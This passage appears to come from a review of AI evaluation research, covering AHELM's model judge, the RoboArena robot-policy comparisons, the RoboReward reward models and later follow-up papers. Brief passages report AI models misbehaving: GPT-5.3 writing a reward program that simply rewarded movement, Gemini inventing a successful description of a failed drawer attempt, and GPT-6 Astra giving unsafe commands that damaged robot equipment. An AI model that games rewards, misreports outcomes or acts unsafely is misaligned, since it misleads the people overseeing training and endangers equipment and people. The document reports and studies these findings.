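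Either way, the evidence is weak. With 17 systems in the comparison, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05. Gemini showed no significant gap in a second test on the same dataset (p = 0.34) or in a test on a different dataset (p = 0.21), where it did slightly better with men.

#### How far to trust the model judge

AHELM uses GPT-4o to score captions and answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o receives only the tested model's answer and a reference answer, not the recording. To check its scoring, four people scored 197 answers using the same instructions. GPT-4o's score matched theirs exactly 50.8% of the time and was within one point 83.8% of the time.

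In the team's table of results, GPT-4o was stricter than the human rater on 62 answers and more lenient on 35, and its average score was 2.94, compared with 3.18 for the humans. This wouldn't affect the ranking if GPT-4o were equally strict with every model, but nobody has shown that it is. The team had not yet tested whether a different judge would change the leaderboard.

Agreement at this level is high enough to separate models whose averages over hundreds of answers are far apart, but too low to rely on the score of a single answer or to separate two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash that scored 3.339 and 3.331 on reasoning. The mean win rate counts even a gap that small as a win.

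Only one person scored each answer, so it is hard to say how good 50.8% is. Two people might not have agreed any more often. HEIM had five raters per image, which would have allowed a comparison with agreement between people.

GPT-4o both wrote and graded the baselines' answers, which could also have biased the scores in their favor. Any such bias cannot have helped them much on sound captions, where they took the last three places.

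### The leaderboards since publication

The leaderboards for HEIM, VHELM and AHELM are still online, but like the rest of HELM they have been closed to new results since June 2026. It is unclear when each was last updated. The results in the papers stop at July 2023 for HEIM, September 2024 for VHELM and June 2025 for AHELM.

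## Blind comparisons and reward tests for robots

Lee's robotics papers are about robot policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many earlier policies learned a few tasks in one setting, so a fixed test could check them. General-purpose policies are as hard to assess as other foundation models because they should work in rooms and follow instructions that were not in their training data, and a dozen set tasks cover very little of that range.

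Fixed tests are also harder to run on robots than on language models. Every language model can receive the same question, but two laboratories can't easily reproduce the same table, lighting, camera angles and object positions. Even two robots of the same make differ slightly. Researchers have usually responded by testing a handful of tasks in one place. Simulators make conditions repeatable, but their results sometimes don't match those from real robots.

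### RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) requires matching conditions only within each comparison of two policies and lets everything else vary, instead of trying to standardise the tasks. The idea comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Lee is one of the paper's three core contributors. According to its appendix, Lee worked on the design of the system and the experiments, ran robot evaluations, and helped write the paper.

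A central server picks two policies at random for an evaluator, who arranges a scene and types an instruction. The evaluator runs one policy, returns the objects as closely as possible to their original positions, and runs the other. Both policies run on remote computers, and the evaluator sees only their network addresses, not their names. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which one they preferred and why.

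The preference often adds information to the scores. The two disagreed in 11% of comparisons, usually because they captured different things. In one case, both policies finished the task, but one dropped the mouse it was carrying and had to pick it up again.

#### From preferences to a ranking

The standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score. If A has ability a and B has ability b,

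P(A beats B) = sigmoid(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If policy A has ability a = 1 and policy B has ability b = 0, A should win 73% of the time. The curve is the same as in the Rasch model that HELM uses, with a second policy in place of a question. The software tries to find the abilities that best fit all the results.

Bradley-Terry assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, which is exactly what RoboArena gave up. If a task is so hard that both policies fail, the result says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added a task difficulty t and treated each policy as succeeding or failing independently. A wins outright if it succeeds and B fails:

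P(A wins outright) = sigmoid(a − t) × (1 − sigmoid(b − t))

With the same abilities as before, A wins outright 37% of the time and B 13% on a task of difficulty 0. At difficulty 3, A wins outright 11% of the time and B 4%. A's wins still outnumber B's by about 2.7 to 1, but only about one comparison in six has an outright winner, down from one in two. An evaluator would need to run many more hard tasks to learn the same amount.

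The full model also lets each policy be better or worse at particular kinds of task, so that a specialist in folding cloth doesn't look strong at everything. The software infers how hard a task is and what kind it is from the preferences alone, by sorting the comparisons into hidden groups, 60 by default. With seven policies, the model has more than 500 adjustable numbers, so the estimates for individual groups are probably unreliable even if the overall ranking is good.

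#### What the comparisons found

Evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting RoboArena ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The team ranked all seven policies by average progress, then compared this reference ranking with RoboArena's and with the ranking from a conventional test of 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy.

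RoboArena's ranking came closer to the reference ranking than the conventional test's did, and the version that included task difficulty came closest. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, RoboArena had an advantage because the reference ranking used the same tasks, scenes and evaluators as RoboArena. Checking both methods against a third set of tasks would have been fairer. Still, the result suggests that 17 tasks are too few to rank general-purpose policies reliably.

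The runs also showed the policies' limits in 2025. They were fairly good at picking up and putting down objects, but often failed with tools, cloth or multi-step instructions. The strongest policy, π0-FAST-DROID, moved even when told to do nothing.

Atreya and colleagues describe several limits of RoboArena. They used only one robot platform, DROID, which has a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. Because evaluators choose their own scenes, it is poorly suited to isolating the effect of one change, such as a new camera angle. Developers might also learn to do well in the ranking without improving their policies in general.

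The team did not test what would happen if evaluators were dishonest, for instance by entering random preferences. This could matter because RoboArena recruits evaluators by giving them a credit for each comparison, which they can use to have their own policy tested by others. Many evaluators will therefore have a policy in the ranking, and some might recognise it from the way it moves.

### RoboReward

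Scores are also useful for training robots. In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts its policy towards whatever scored well. A person can do the scoring, but has to watch every attempt. A reward model scores how well a task was done so that another system can learn from the score.

Replacing the person can make the results less credible. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that cheaper and more frequent judgements were generally less credible. They place RoboArena among the human judgements, which are expensive but close to what people want from the robot.

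In *RoboReward* (January 2026), Lee and colleagues tested how well vision-language models could do the scoring and trained two reward models of their own. The model watches a video of the whole attempt and gives one score for the final result:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small change, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements missed |
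| 4 | One minor requirement missed |
| 5 | Everything done |

The team chose a five-point progress scale after experiments in simulation. Robots learned faster from a reward model that scored progress than from one that only judged success or failure. The five-point scale worked about as well as a continuous one and is easier for people to apply consistently.

#### Making failures out of successes

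A reward model needs examples of failure, but most large collections of robot videos consist of successful demonstrations. The team created failure examples from these demonstrations in two ways, without making new videos.

One method was to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows success if that was the instruction, partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if the instruction was to clean the pot. The other method was to keep the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot seems to stop partway.

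OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described the videos, planned the false instructions and checked the results, while a small Qwen model wrote the instructions. The team added real successes and failures from RoboArena and converted the evaluators' progress scores to the five-point scale. This gave 45,072 training examples. Without the artificial failures, the smaller reward model's average error on the benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

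#### The benchmark

The team measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |predicted score − correct score|

If three videos should score 5, 3 and 1, and a model gives them 4, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2. The mean absolute error, for which lower is better, is therefore 1.

Lee and colleagues used the HELM software to test 22 models on 2,831 episodes, each of which a person had checked. RoboReward 8B, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.691, then GPT-5 with 0.811 and RoboReward 4B with 0.845. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906.

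The lead over GPT-5 mini is small. The overall error is an average over 23 collections of videos, and GPT-5 mini did better on 12 of them. Each collection counts equally, so one with 19 episodes has as much weight as RoboArena, which has 1,000.

The way the team made the benchmark may also have favored GPT-5 mini. The model had filtered the labels, and the person checking them could see its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each one. On the RoboArena episodes, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of the Qwen model from which the team built RoboReward 8B. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error there too, at 0.768, so its first place doesn't depend only on labels that GPT-5 mini helped to make.

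#### Training a real robot

The team then used the scores to train a robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Source of rewards | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials. Successes rose from one under the starting policy to ten on the first task, and from two to sixteen on the second, improvements too large to plausibly be explained by luck in those trials. The gap between RoboReward and human rewards is much less certain, at five successes on the first task and two on the second. The paper reports no repeat training runs on the real robot, and the experiment did not include GPT-5 mini, the closest rival on the benchmark.

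Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut, but only 2 to one that opened the drawer. When the team asked for a description of the failed attempt, Gemini generated one in which the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. A robot trained with such scores as rewards would sometimes learn to repeat its failures.

### Have RoboReward's results held up?

The newest OpenAI model in the January comparison was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In October, *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models on the same benchmark and introduced Flora, a set of open models from NVIDIA for labelling robot videos.

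| Model | Mean absolute error | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flora's reward model | 0.400 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | October 2026 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | January 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | October 2026 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | October 2026 |

RoboReward 8B no longer ranks first, but on these figures it still beats most of the much larger general-purpose models released since. This supports the paper's main claim that a small model with the right training can outperform a large one without it. Flora's reward model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that NVIDIA trained for this task, also supports the claim.

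However, Leng and colleagues took RoboReward's figure from the original paper instead of rerunning the model, and a rerun elsewhere found larger errors. *Robo2Process* (June 2026), a paper on how well models follow the steps of a robot's task, reports an error of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B on the RoboArena episodes, compared with the original 0.768, and 1.089 for RoboReward 4B, compared with 0.806. A different prompt or choice of video frames might explain this, but a reward model that is so sensitive to its setup would be harder to rely on.

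The advantage of the larger RoboReward model may also be specific to its own benchmark. *Robometer* (March 2026), a paper on a rival reward model, reports that RoboReward 8B and 4B performed similarly on robot data unlike their training data. It attributes the stronger results of larger models on the RoboReward benchmark to the five-point scale and to scoring only the end of an attempt. The paper also reports that a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's training data had an error of 0.75, lower than RoboReward 4B's.

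There is less evidence about training real robots with RoboReward. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that a robot trained with RoboReward failed to pick up a pot and place it to one side, while one trained with the paper's own method succeeded. It also shows an attempt that deserved a 1 but received a 5 from RoboReward 8B. A competitor chose these examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

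A reward model can also have a good average on the RoboReward benchmark but score inconsistently. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines whether reward models give the same robot attempt the same score when someone rewords the instruction, as a sound model should. The RoboReward benchmark doesn't test for this.

#### Newer reward models

Several newer systems score an attempt while it is under way, which can show where the robot went wrong. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to score individual video frames. They used the progress scores to weight a robot's training examples, which improved results over ordinary training on demonstrations in all four real tasks they tried, across two kinds of robot.

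In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to get good rewards from general-purpose models without extra training. They found that these models are biased toward judging that the robot succeeded. When they told GPT-5.3 that a video of a robot folding a shirt showed it unfolding the shirt, the model wrote a program that simply rewarded movement. To correct this, they have a model describe the video without being told the task, then separately score the description against an explicit standard of success. On the RoboReward benchmark, this method roughly matched RoboReward when used with Gemini 3 Flash and outperformed it with GPT-6 Astra.

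Finding the moment of failure remains difficult, even for models that can judge the final result well. Leng and colleagues built their own test of 40 two-armed robot episodes. Flora detected 53.3% of the half-second steps in which the robot failed, but it also wrongly marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. No other model detected more than 11.7% of the failed steps, and GPT-6 Astra detected none.

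### General-purpose models as robot policies

By autumn 2026 general-purpose models could also control robots without a specialised robot policy. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine such models operate a pair of real robot arms on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%. The best scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October.

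These scores give credit for partial progress, and the models seldom finished a whole task within the 40-action limit. More time would probably help. Leet and colleagues cite a separate study in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task setups, though it was slow and expensive. Their own scores come from GPT-6 Astra, which graded every trial from the camera footage, including its own.

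*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with specialised policies in simulation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.34% for the best of 40 publicly listed robot policies and less than 1% for GPT-5.5. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the general-purpose models received extra written task descriptions. The team also tried Astra on real robots but stopped after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment.

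Astra led overall, but its results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 40% of the time on a task that involved solving an equation, where no specialised policy succeeded. When building a tower, it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the best specialised policy. A different selection of tasks could easily have put a specialised policy first. RoboArena was meant to avoid this weakness of fixed tests.
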